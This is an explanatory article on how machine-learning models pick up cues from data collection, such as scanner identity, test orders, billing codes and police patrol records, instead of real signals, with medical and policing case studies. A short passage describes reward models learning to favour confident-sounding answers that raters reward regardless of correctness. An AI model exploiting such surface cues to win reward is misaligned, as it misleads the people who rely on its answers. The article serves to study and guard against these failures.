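# Models That Learn the Data Collector's Beliefs Instead of Facts About the World

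## What does it mean for a model to learn how its data were collected?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make predictions from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a model, a rule that turns a new input into a prediction. Developers usually hold back part of the labelled data, the test set, and score the model on it after training.

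The collection process is everything that determines which examples enter a dataset, what form their records take and how they get their labels. For a set of X-rays, people decide which patients to scan and on which machine, export the files and record the diagnoses. This process leaves traces in the data, and a model can learn those traces alongside the signs of disease, or in place of them. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, see no point in blaming the model for this, because the algorithm cannot separate patterns of disease from patterns of hospital procedure and so uses every pattern available.

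A collection cue is a feature of the input that comes from the collection process rather than from the thing the label should describe. It is one kind of shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails where people intend to use the model. Other shortcuts have natural origins. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow at the beach. Cows spend their time on grass no matter who takes the picture. A collection cue, by contrast, depends on the people who gathered the data, and it stops working when other people gather data differently.

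Measuring how useful a cue is requires a way to score predictions. A common score is the AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example (a diseased patient, say) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. The standard convention, set out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), gives ties half credit. AUC measures only ranking, so a classifier can have the same AUC in two groups even if the share of its alarms that are correct differs. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs two patient groups in which a classifier has an AUC of 0.934, but 94% of its alarms are correct in the group where half the patients are ill, compared with 47% in the group where 5% are ill.

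### Three routes into the data

A model's input data can reflect the judgement of the people who collected them. Doctors order many tests because they suspect something, so the presence of a test in a patient's record reflects a doctor's opinion, whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 common types of laboratory test. For 233 of those types, the mere presence of an order was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years. Gaps in a record can be informative for the same reason. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* makes this point about blood tests that doctors did not order.

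Labels can also depend on judgement. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) tests for this by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A laboratory's biopsy result would stay the same, but a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a brain scan would change, because the radiologist works from the image. A model trained on such outlines learns to reproduce how those radiologists draw, not the true anatomy. If they all draw generously, generous outlines count as correct in that dataset. The same is true of any annotator, meaning a person who writes or labels examples for a classifier.

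In the remaining route, a habit of the collectors coincides with the label, and nobody needs to have held an opinion about the individual example. Suppose, as Lasko and colleagues do, that researchers take mostly ill patients from one source and mostly healthy patients from another, and number the first group before the second. A low patient number then predicts disease. Similarly, if sick patients tend to go to one scanner and its images have a recognisable texture, that texture predicts disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found that a hip-fracture model's predictions came mainly from scanner and hospital variables like these, together with patient traits.

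Real datasets mix these routes. The texture of an emergency scanner's images comes from its hardware, but a patient is in that scanner because a nurse or doctor thought the case was urgent. Castro and colleagues describe a dataset of skin lesions with sound biopsy labels, where inclusion still depends on judgement. Dermatologists biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious, so the dataset lacks the ordinary moles that nobody worried about.

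Which route is at work still matters, because the consequences differ. An experienced doctor's suspicion is evidence about the patient. Lasko and colleagues point out that radiologists want to know who ordered a film and why, and they see no reason to withhold the same information from a model. The larger problem is that a doctor may consult the model, get the same suspicion back, and mistake it for a second opinion. An annotator's error in the label is harder to deal with, since the test set's labels contain the same error and the model scores higher for repeating it. A patient number carries no medical knowledge, and a model that relies on it fails when someone numbers the patients differently.

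### Why training favours the cue

Bayes' rule gives the chance of disease once the evidence is in. Write "signs" for what the image shows of the patient's body and "cue" for what it shows of the collection process. In terms of odds (the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease), the rule reads:

odds of disease given signs and cue = odds of disease given the cue alone × likelihood ratio of the signs

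The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the signs among diseased patients divided by their frequency among healthy ones, counting only images with that cue. If disease is more common among patients imaged on one scanner than on another, the first factor (the prior odds of disease) differs between the scanners. The same signs then justify different predictions, unless a difference in the likelihood ratio exactly cancels this one.

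Training pushes a model towards this answer. The usual penalties for a wrong prediction, such as the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, are lowest on average when the model's output equals the true probability of the label given everything in the input. *MinShap* (2026) proves that leaving out an input, such as the cue, reduces accuracy unless the label is independent of that input once the other inputs are known. The penalty does not depend on whether the information came from a lung or from a machine.

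That result describes the best possible predictor, and an actual network may perform worse or learn a different solution. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape and position each determined the label completely, so the penalty gave the network no reason to prefer either. The network learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance. They say a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so what a model learns also depends on its design. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that even if researchers can read the scanner's identity from a model's internal representation,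 that alone does not show that the model's predictions rely on it.

### An example with two scanners

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images, of which 200 show disease. Its emergency scanner took 160 of the diseased images and 240 healthy ones. Its outpatient scanner took the other 40 diseased images and 560 healthy ones. Disease therefore appears in 40% of emergency images and about 7% of outpatient images.

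Suppose a model uses only which scanner took the image, and scores emergency images higher. If one diseased and one healthy image are drawn at random, the chance that the diseased image is from the emergency scanner and the healthy one from the outpatient scanner is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. In another 38% of draws, both images come from the same scanner and tie, which earns half credit, or 0.19. The AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, so the model would look like a moderately good diagnostic tool even though it has no information about anyone's body.

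The example now also includes a real sign of disease, a shadow that appears in 70% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones regardless of the scanner, so its likelihood ratio is 7. The counts are as follows.

| Scanner and finding | Diseased | Healthy | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, shadow | 112 | 24 | 82% |
| Outpatient, shadow | 28 | 56 | 33% |
| Emergency, no shadow | 48 | 216 | 18% |
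| Outpatient, no shadow | 12 | 504 | 2% |

A patient with the same shadow has an 82% chance of disease if scanned on one machine and a 33% chance if scanned on the other. Both figures are correct for this hospital. A model that used the shadow alone would give every patient with a shadow the average probability, 64%, and its AUC would be 0.80. Adding the scanner as an input raises the AUC to about 0.89 and lowers the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.106 to 0.089. Any training procedure that works well will find that improvement, unless someone first reweights the images so that disease is equally common on both machines.

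Then the model moves to a hospital with a single scanner. Every image there carries the same cue, so the cue cannot help rank patients and has an AUC of 0.5 on its own. The full model's AUC falls to 0.80, which is what the shadow alone provides. The model's probabilities may be affected more than its ranking. If a fifth of the new hospital's patients are ill, a shadow there means a 64% chance of disease. But the model will report 82% for every patient with a shadow if the images resemble those from the old emergency scanner, and 33% if they resemble those from the outpatient scanner. This error does not change the AUC, because all the scores shift together and the ranking stays the same.

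### Two neighbouring problems

Temporal leakage is the use of information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by fixing a prediction time for each task and marking every field in the patient record as available or unavailable at that time. For a model that predicts death in hospital at admission, the length of the stay and the procedures doctors later perform are unavailable. In an earlier mortality study that Bao and colleagues used to calibrate their benchmark, adding the unavailable fields raised average precision (a score that, unlike AUC, depends on how rare the outcome is) from 0.242 to 0.444. They also had AI systems build clinical models. In September 2026 runs, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6-astra each picked unavailable fields in all ten runs when they were given no instructions about timing, and in none of ten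 when they were instructed to make the prediction at admission.

A check of this sort does not stop a model from using the identity of the emergency scanner, because that is known as soon as the image exists and using it breaks no rule about time. Some items fall under both headings. For example, an order for antibiotics reflects a doctor's suspicion of infection, and it may also come after the prediction would have been useful.

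Overlap between training and test data is a separate problem. If copies of the same record appear in both sets, a model can score well by memorising them. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) reports that duplicates raised the AUC by up to 0.048, on an artificial dataset with many variables. The remedy is to remove the copies and keep all of a patient's records in the same set. Lasko and colleagues describe how the developers of CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, first split their data by image, so that some patients appeared in both training and test sets. Correcting this mistake did not solve the larger problem, as the model still failed to generalise to other hospitals.

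Researchers define "leakage" differently. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, apply the term to any spurious relationship that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data, including collection cues. They reserve "temporal leakage" for test data that are older than the training data. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object to part of this classification. They argue that an unrepresentative test set biases the evaluation but does not leak information.

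### Why held-out data from the same source cannot reveal the problem

Suppose the developers of the two-scanner model had set aside a random fifth of their images as a test set. On average, it would contain 32 diseased and 48 healthy emergency images, and 8 diseased and 112 healthy outpatient images. These proportions match the training data, so the scanner predicts disease just as well in the test set, and the expected AUC is again about 0.89. This test can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on the scanner or on a second real sign of disease that is equally predictive, since the score would be the same either way.

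Repeating the test on new random splits of the same data does not help either. Baygin and colleagues observe that this reduces the variation around an estimate, but the estimate still measures the wrong quantity, and that data with all centres mixed together cannot support a claim about a new centre. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) describes performance on datasets of this kind as "high, reproducible and uninformative". Pooling data from several hospitals also offers less protection than one might expect. According to Lasko and colleagues, a model that fails at a second site often recovers once developers add that site's data to both the training and the test sets, but can then perform little better than chance at a third.

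### Reward models

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, depend on similar labelled data. A rater, a person who compares or scores AI answers, reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The two answers and the recorded choice form a preference pair. A reward model learns from many preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score, and developers use the score to train a language model or to select among its outputs. Under the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*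 (2026), emphasises that people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. If confident answers are chosen more often than their correctness explains, then confidence adds information about the label, and the argument from Bayes' rule applies to it as it did to the scanner. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from such a case, a reward model that exploits surface cues that really do predict the chosen answer in its training data. With human raters, however, the label is itself an opinion, and there is usually no independent test, such as a biopsy, to check it against.

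## What happens when records show what professionals suspected?

Hospital records contain many professional opinions that researchers can check against what later happened to the patient. Agniel and colleagues did this in their Boston study, where, as noted earlier, the mere presence of an order was associated with three-year survival for most types of laboratory test. For 211 of those types, patients with an order were more likely to die than patients of the same age, sex and race without one. For the other 22, they were less likely to die. These 22 include cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups, so an order can mean either that a doctor is worried or that a healthy person came in for a physical.

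The timing of a test also helps predict survival. The white blood cell count rises in many infections and falls in some immune disorders, yet patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to survive three years (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). The time between tests matters too. Of the patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous count, 78.9% survived, compared with 95.3% of those with a high count and no other test for at least a year. Doctors rarely repeat a blood count within hours unless they think the patient is sick.

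To compare timing with results more generally, Agniel and colleagues built simple models for each type of test. All included the patient's age, sex and race. One added the test result and any flag marking it as abnormal, and another added the hour, the weekday and the time since the last test of the same type. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or the two combined predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. In 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

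These models were deliberately simple. A fuller one would include diagnoses and drugs, which might make the timing less informative. A test at 4 am can also be routine. *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients* reports that 30% of 3.6 million blood draws at 18 hospitals took place between 4 and 7 am. Staff collect routine samples early so that the results are ready for morning rounds. An early test therefore partly shows that the patient spent the night in hospital, and Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival. Some blood values also follow a real daily rhythm, but researchers can mistake hospital routine for biology. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily cycle in the glucose levels of critically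 ill patients to the body clock, and later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling the sicker patients more often.

### Predicting death from the hospital bill

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could make predictions from doctors' actions, with almost no direct information about the patient's body. The researchers used billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. A bill shows that someone ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result. The records contained no vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers gave a neural network the charges through the first calendar day, demographic details, and facts about the admission, such as whether it was an emergency.

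The network predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, while a published model with access to full medical records had reached 0.95. The AUCs were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays.

The comparison is rough. The full-record model came from two hospitals, its developers had tuned it to each of them, and it had 24 hours of data. The billing model covered all 973 hospitals and had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. Those differences probably held the billing model back. But the patients also differed, and death is easier to predict in some populations than in others, so the gap of 0.06 can't be interpreted precisely. Demographics and admission details alone also accounted for much of the performance, and a patient's age doesn't reflect what a doctor suspected.

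A similar score also doesn't prove that the full-record model relied on doctors' actions. Doctors order tests in response to what they see, so orders and vital signs carry overlapping information, and two models can reach similar scores with different inputs. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues seem right to conclude only that a developer who claims a model gives doctors new information should first show that it beats a model trained on the doctors' actions alone, since its predictions may otherwise just reflect what the doctors already suspected.

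They also describe how such a model could mislead. A doctor suspects a deadly condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that responds to the order still reports a high risk. The doctor may then order more tests because of the model's report, and those orders no longer mean what similar orders meant in the training data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most useful before a doctor has noticed anything. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, built a widely used model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes during a hospital stay. Its inputs included antibiotic orders.

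Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, and they varied the cut-off. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were treating or investigating a possible case, which was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of its alerts were false.

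The last cut-off removes a lot, because doctors usually act before a case meets the formal criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already placed at least one of those orders by then. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures made the largest difference. The AUC was 0.53 before the first culture and 0.61 before the first order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues suggest this is because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

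These drops do not measure how much suspicion contributed. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 comes from discarding predictions about patients who already had sepsis, which would show in their physical signs as well as their charts. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more relevant, but moving the cut-off earlier changes several things at once. Patients are at an earlier stage of illness, so their physical signs are likely to be fainter. Their records are also shorter, with a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders instead of 79. The scoring method matters too, because removing predictions can lower a patient's highest score but never raise it. Patients whose records stop early therefore tend to score low whatever the model has learned, which may help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5.

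Kamran and colleagues checked this with a second model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so much of the Epic model's drop could have happened without any orders among its inputs. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.06 more (0.15 against 0.09), but this gap does not measure the effect of suspicion, because the models also differed in their training data and a difference in AUC cannot be split cleanly into separate causes. The second model's inputs also depended partly on judgement, since a worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often.

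A cut-off at the first order can also err in the other direction, by leaving some of the doctor's suspicion in the earlier data. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a doctor may be concerned for some time before writing anything down.

### The updated model

Epic released a new version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They ran a similar check, moving the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and this time the results changed very little.

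| Model and health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before the first relevant order |
|---|---|---|
| Original Epic model, Michigan | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Comparison model without orders, Michigan | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Updated Epic model, Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Updated Epic model, Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Updated Epic model, Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Updated Epic model, MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

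Among the sepsis patients whom the new model flagged, its median lead over the first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. So the original model's failure does not show that every sepsis model copies its doctors. The two studies define sepsis differently, though, which makes the top and bottom of the table hard to compare. Wong and colleagues also ran the original model silently on their own patients, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria. Part of the apparent improvement must therefore come from differences in patients and definitions. The new model still did better than the original at every site, both before patients met the criteria and before the first order.

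A larger caveat is that a patient could count as a case only if doctors suspected an infection. The study required failing organs and a suspected infection, which the researchers defined as a culture plus at least two doses of antibiotics. It therefore measures how early the model flags people whom doctors went on to treat. A hospital would mainly want the model to find people doctors would have missed, and the study cannot show whether it does. The alerts were also live, so a high score could have prompted the culture that made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

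Two other facts limit what a hospital can conclude. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and excluding patients who met the criteria in that hour removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results do not show how it would perform without local tuning.

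### Late information and timely judgement

Yang and colleagues distinguish information that arrives too late from information that is on time but depends on a clinician's judgement. Late information, such as a discharge code or a result the laboratory had not yet reported, causes temporal leakage. The remedy is to reconstruct the record exactly as it stood when the prediction was made.

An unplanned lactate test passes this check because the order is already in the record when the model runs. But someone ordered the test because they thought the patient might be deteriorating, so the model won't have that information until someone suspects a problem. A good score on records that contain such orders is sound evidence that the model can rank patients already under investigation, but poor evidence that it can detect deterioration before anyone suspects it. Correct timestamps don't show which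 of these uses the hospital intends.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which of 1,956 spine-surgery patients would go home the day after their operation. They filtered the notes by time, keeping only those from the day of the operation for patients who did go home the next day. The words that contributed most to the predictions still included "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc", because clinicians write things like "likely home tomorrow" in their notes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of this language is legitimate planning. Predictions based on the surgeon's forecast would help a manager who needs to know how many beds will be free, but they would not give the surgeon an independent view of whether the patient is ready.

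Judgement can also affect the outcome that a model learns to predict, even when the inputs contain none of it, as with the sepsis label that required antibiotics. Treatment affects the outcome too. If doctors recognise a dangerous condition early and treat it well, many of the patients survive, and a model trained on deaths may learn that people with those signs are at low risk, which is true only while doctors keep treating them. Yang and colleagues class this as a causal problem, which more careful use of timestamps cannot fix.

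### Cost as a stand-in for illness

When a model's training label records an institution's response, a more accurate model reproduces that response more closely. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The program predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But cost also depends on whether people get care, and Black patients had less access to it. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

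Suppose two people have the same illness, but one sees a doctor half as often because the clinic is far away and closes early. That person's bills are lower, so a perfect predictor of cost would give them a lower score, which would count as correct on a test set labelled with cost. Hiding race from the model would not help much, because the difference is in the label.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A count of recorded conditions still misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, so even this label depends partly on access to care.

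### Police records as a stand-in for crime

Police records have the same weakness, since officers find more crime in the places where they look for it. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, apart from differences in population.

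Lum and Isaac then gave the city's drug-crime records to an algorithm that PredPol, a vendor of policing software, had published. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, write out its central formula. For each square on a map of the city, the predicted rate of crime at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's baseline rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of the crimes already recorded there. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω. The increase then fades at a speed set by ω, adding up to θ expected crimes over all future time. The formula has no term for how many officers were watching, so a crime that police discovered because they were patrolling the square counts the same as any other.

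On the Oakland data, the algorithm would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey estimates showed roughly equal drug use. Lum and Isaac also simulated what happens when predictions steer later data collection. For each day of 2011, they increased the recorded crimes in the targeted squares by 20%, as if extra patrols had found them, and fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted rates in the targeted squares and elsewhere kept growing. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows how the feedback loop would work but doesn't measure its strength in any real city.

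Critics raised several objections to the study. It did not use predictions that any police force had acted on, as The Markup (2021) notes. PredPol told the news site Mic that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drug crime was a test case, chosen because health surveys provide data for comparison. The records also included reported incidents that led to no arrest. The feedback can occur even when the initial data are unbiased, because a representative record becomes unrepresentative if patrols add to it wherever they go.

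The best evidence on the other side comes from Brantingham and colleagues' analysis of a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, most of which come from victims. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes marked on the map roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did crime there, or nearly so. Arrests per crime stayed level in two divisions and fell in the third.

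This is reassuring about one system with one kind of data. But the trial compared an algorithm with analysts, so any bias they shared would not appear in the difference. It was also a poor test for slow feedback, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same neighbourhoods, and any gradual distortion of the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if the inputs were arrests or crimes that police pursue at their discretion. This is fairly close to Lum and Isaac's position on drug data. The two groups still disagree about reports from the public, which Lum considers biased too, because some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than others.

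### When is a professional's judgement worth keeping?

Developers need not strip professional judgement out of their data, and Agniel and colleagues argue against treating it as noise. A doctor who orders a blood count at 4 am has examined the patient, heard the complaint and drawn on years of practice, and much of that appears nowhere else in the record. A researcher with insurance claims but no test results could use short gaps between repeated tests to guess which results were abnormal.

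Whether to keep a professional's judgement as a predictor depends mainly on whether it will be available when the model runs. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* describes models for children in emergency departments that use the emergency severity index, a rating of urgency that staff assign at triage. If every child gets a rating on arrival, a model that runs afterwards can fairly use it. Professionals' judgements can also be useful in planning. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think that models built on billing data could help hospitals plan staffing and beds, since managers need a good forecast even if doctors already expected the same outcome.

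The professionals' judgement must be available in the new setting and mean the same thing there. An order for a lactate test is much less informative to a model in a hospital that tests everyone with a fever than in one that tests only patients who look ill. The model can also change the judgement. If doctors begin to wait for its alert before ordering a test, the orders that made the alert accurate will come later or not at all.

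Patients lose most when nobody suspects they are ill. Yang and colleagues observe that the missing orders may be concentrated in places with few resources, or where staff are less likely to recognise the illness, which are the places that most need help. A label based on a doctor's response also marks these overlooked patients as healthy, much as a rater's mistaken preference marks a wrong answer as the better one.

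Developers can sometimes keep both the doctor's judgement and an independent reading by putting them in separate models. In an example from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, one model estimates the risk of a blood clot in the lungs from what the doctor did after seeing a scan, and another estimates it from the scan itself. If the first estimate is low and the second is high, either the software has misread the scan or the doctor has missed a clot, and someone should look again.

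## How do scanners, hospitals and file formats reveal the diagnosis?

The same pixels in an X-ray show both the patient's anatomy and the effects of the machine, so a researcher can't separate the two the way they can separate a doctor's order for a test from its result in a table of hospital records. In their hip-fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues so left the images alone and changed which patients they tested the model on.

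### Hip fractures in New York

The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays that the Mount Sinai Health System took of 9,024 patients between 2008 and 2016, using 12 scanners. About 3% of the images came from patients with a fracture, according to software that extracted diagnoses from the radiologists' notes. The researchers also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

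A network trained on everyday photographs converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The researchers condensed these into ten principal components, the combinations that vary most from image to image, and used them to fit a simple classifier for each variable. All 20 classifiers, including the one for fracture, beat chance. The classifier for the two most common scanner models had an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority of the order and 0.78 for fracture.

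These scores show that the image contains the cues, but not that the fracture classifier used them. A classifier given only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. This overlap is one hint that the fracture classifier relied on the cues, but, as with the hospital bills, it is not proof.

The stronger evidence came from matched test sets. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, the researchers picked a fracture-free X-ray from a patient as similar as possible on chosen variables. They did not retrain the classifier.

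| Variables used to pick the fracture-free X-rays | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

A classifier that detected broken bone would still rank most of these pairs correctly, since only one X-ray in each pair shows a fracture. An AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) suggests at most a slight ability to do this. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 is harder to interpret because matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners. Staff probably send patients with different symptoms to different machines, so the loss of scanner differences may explain part of the drop.

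The design of the model made this outcome more likely. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten principal components, so the classifier's inputs mostly described the machine. The researchers had also shrunk the images to 299 × 299 pixels, which could erase a thin fracture line, and the training set had only 572 images with fractures. The study shows that a model can reach 0.78 while detecting almost no fractures, though other models trained on hip X-rays may work differently.

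The same paper contains a counterexample, a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues at the University of Adelaide had built earlier. Its AUC was 0.99, and it stayed at 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched the test patients. They had fewer variables to match on, so an unrecorded cue could still have helped the model. But to explain that score on its own, the cue would have to separate broken hips from intact ones almost perfectly.

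Badgeley and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference but don't test which mattered. The Adelaide patients all came from emergency departments, so the hospital had handled them more uniformly. The Adelaide team had about twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures, and had checked labels partly by hand. Their system cropped each X-ray to the hip joint before processing it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

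Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who wrongly treats the image model's output as independent of the patient's age, symptoms and other traits. The combined prediction had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the patient variables together, but above the 0.79 for the patient variables alone. However, AUC does not measure whether the doctor became too confident by counting the same evidence twice.

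### COVID-19 and the problem of two sources

In 2020, many researchers reported that deep learning could diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. COVID-19 images were scarce, so researchers often took them from one set of collections and the comparison images from another. Some of the COVID-19 images were copied from PDFs of scientific articles. In several studies, the comparison images showed children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a model could have scored well by using the size of the rib cage to tell children from adults.

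Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, tried to avoid these faults by using high-quality originals and cropping them to the lungs, which removed most of the letters and dates in the corners. They then trained a network on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and pneumonia images from the US National Institutes of Health. On new images from the same two sources, the AUC was 1.00, which was suspicious because expert radiologists find it hard to recognise COVID-19 from an X-ray. On images from other sources, the AUC was 0.38, which is worse than guessing and suggests that features typical of the German images happened to be more common among the negative images in the new test.

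The researchers next took both classes from the regional health system of Valencia, Spain, where one team had prepared both collections. The AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones, so the network may have learned something about the disease. But the pneumonia images were older than the pandemic, so anything that had changed since could still serve as a cue. Cues can also carry over from one collection to another, which makes a good result at one outside hospital weaker evidence than it seems. The network trained on Valencian images correctly classified 88% of the COVID-19 images from an Arkansas hospital, compared with 68% for the network trained on German ones.

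A drop in performance at a new hospital is ambiguous too, because the patients and the severity of their illness change along with the scanner. Hiding the lungs is a more direct test. *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) describes an early experiment in which researchers covered the lungs with a black rectangle and trained a network on the rest of the image. The network could still tell COVID-19 images from the others. This shows that the rest of the image is enough to predict the label, but a network trained on whole images might still use the lungs.

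To find out what such a network uses, researchers have to hide the lungs only after training. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A network trained on whole X-rays from a large Spanish collection had an AUC of 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs showing, so it clearly relied on something outside the lung outline. But that need not be a collection cue, because the fluid gathers at the edge of the lung. When the researchers showed a rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline, the AUC rose to 0.91.

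### Contrast and sharpness

Blacking out or cropping part of an image can remove a cue that appears only there, but contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, including those that show disease. Both vary with the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) devised a way to measure how well these two properties alone predict a label.

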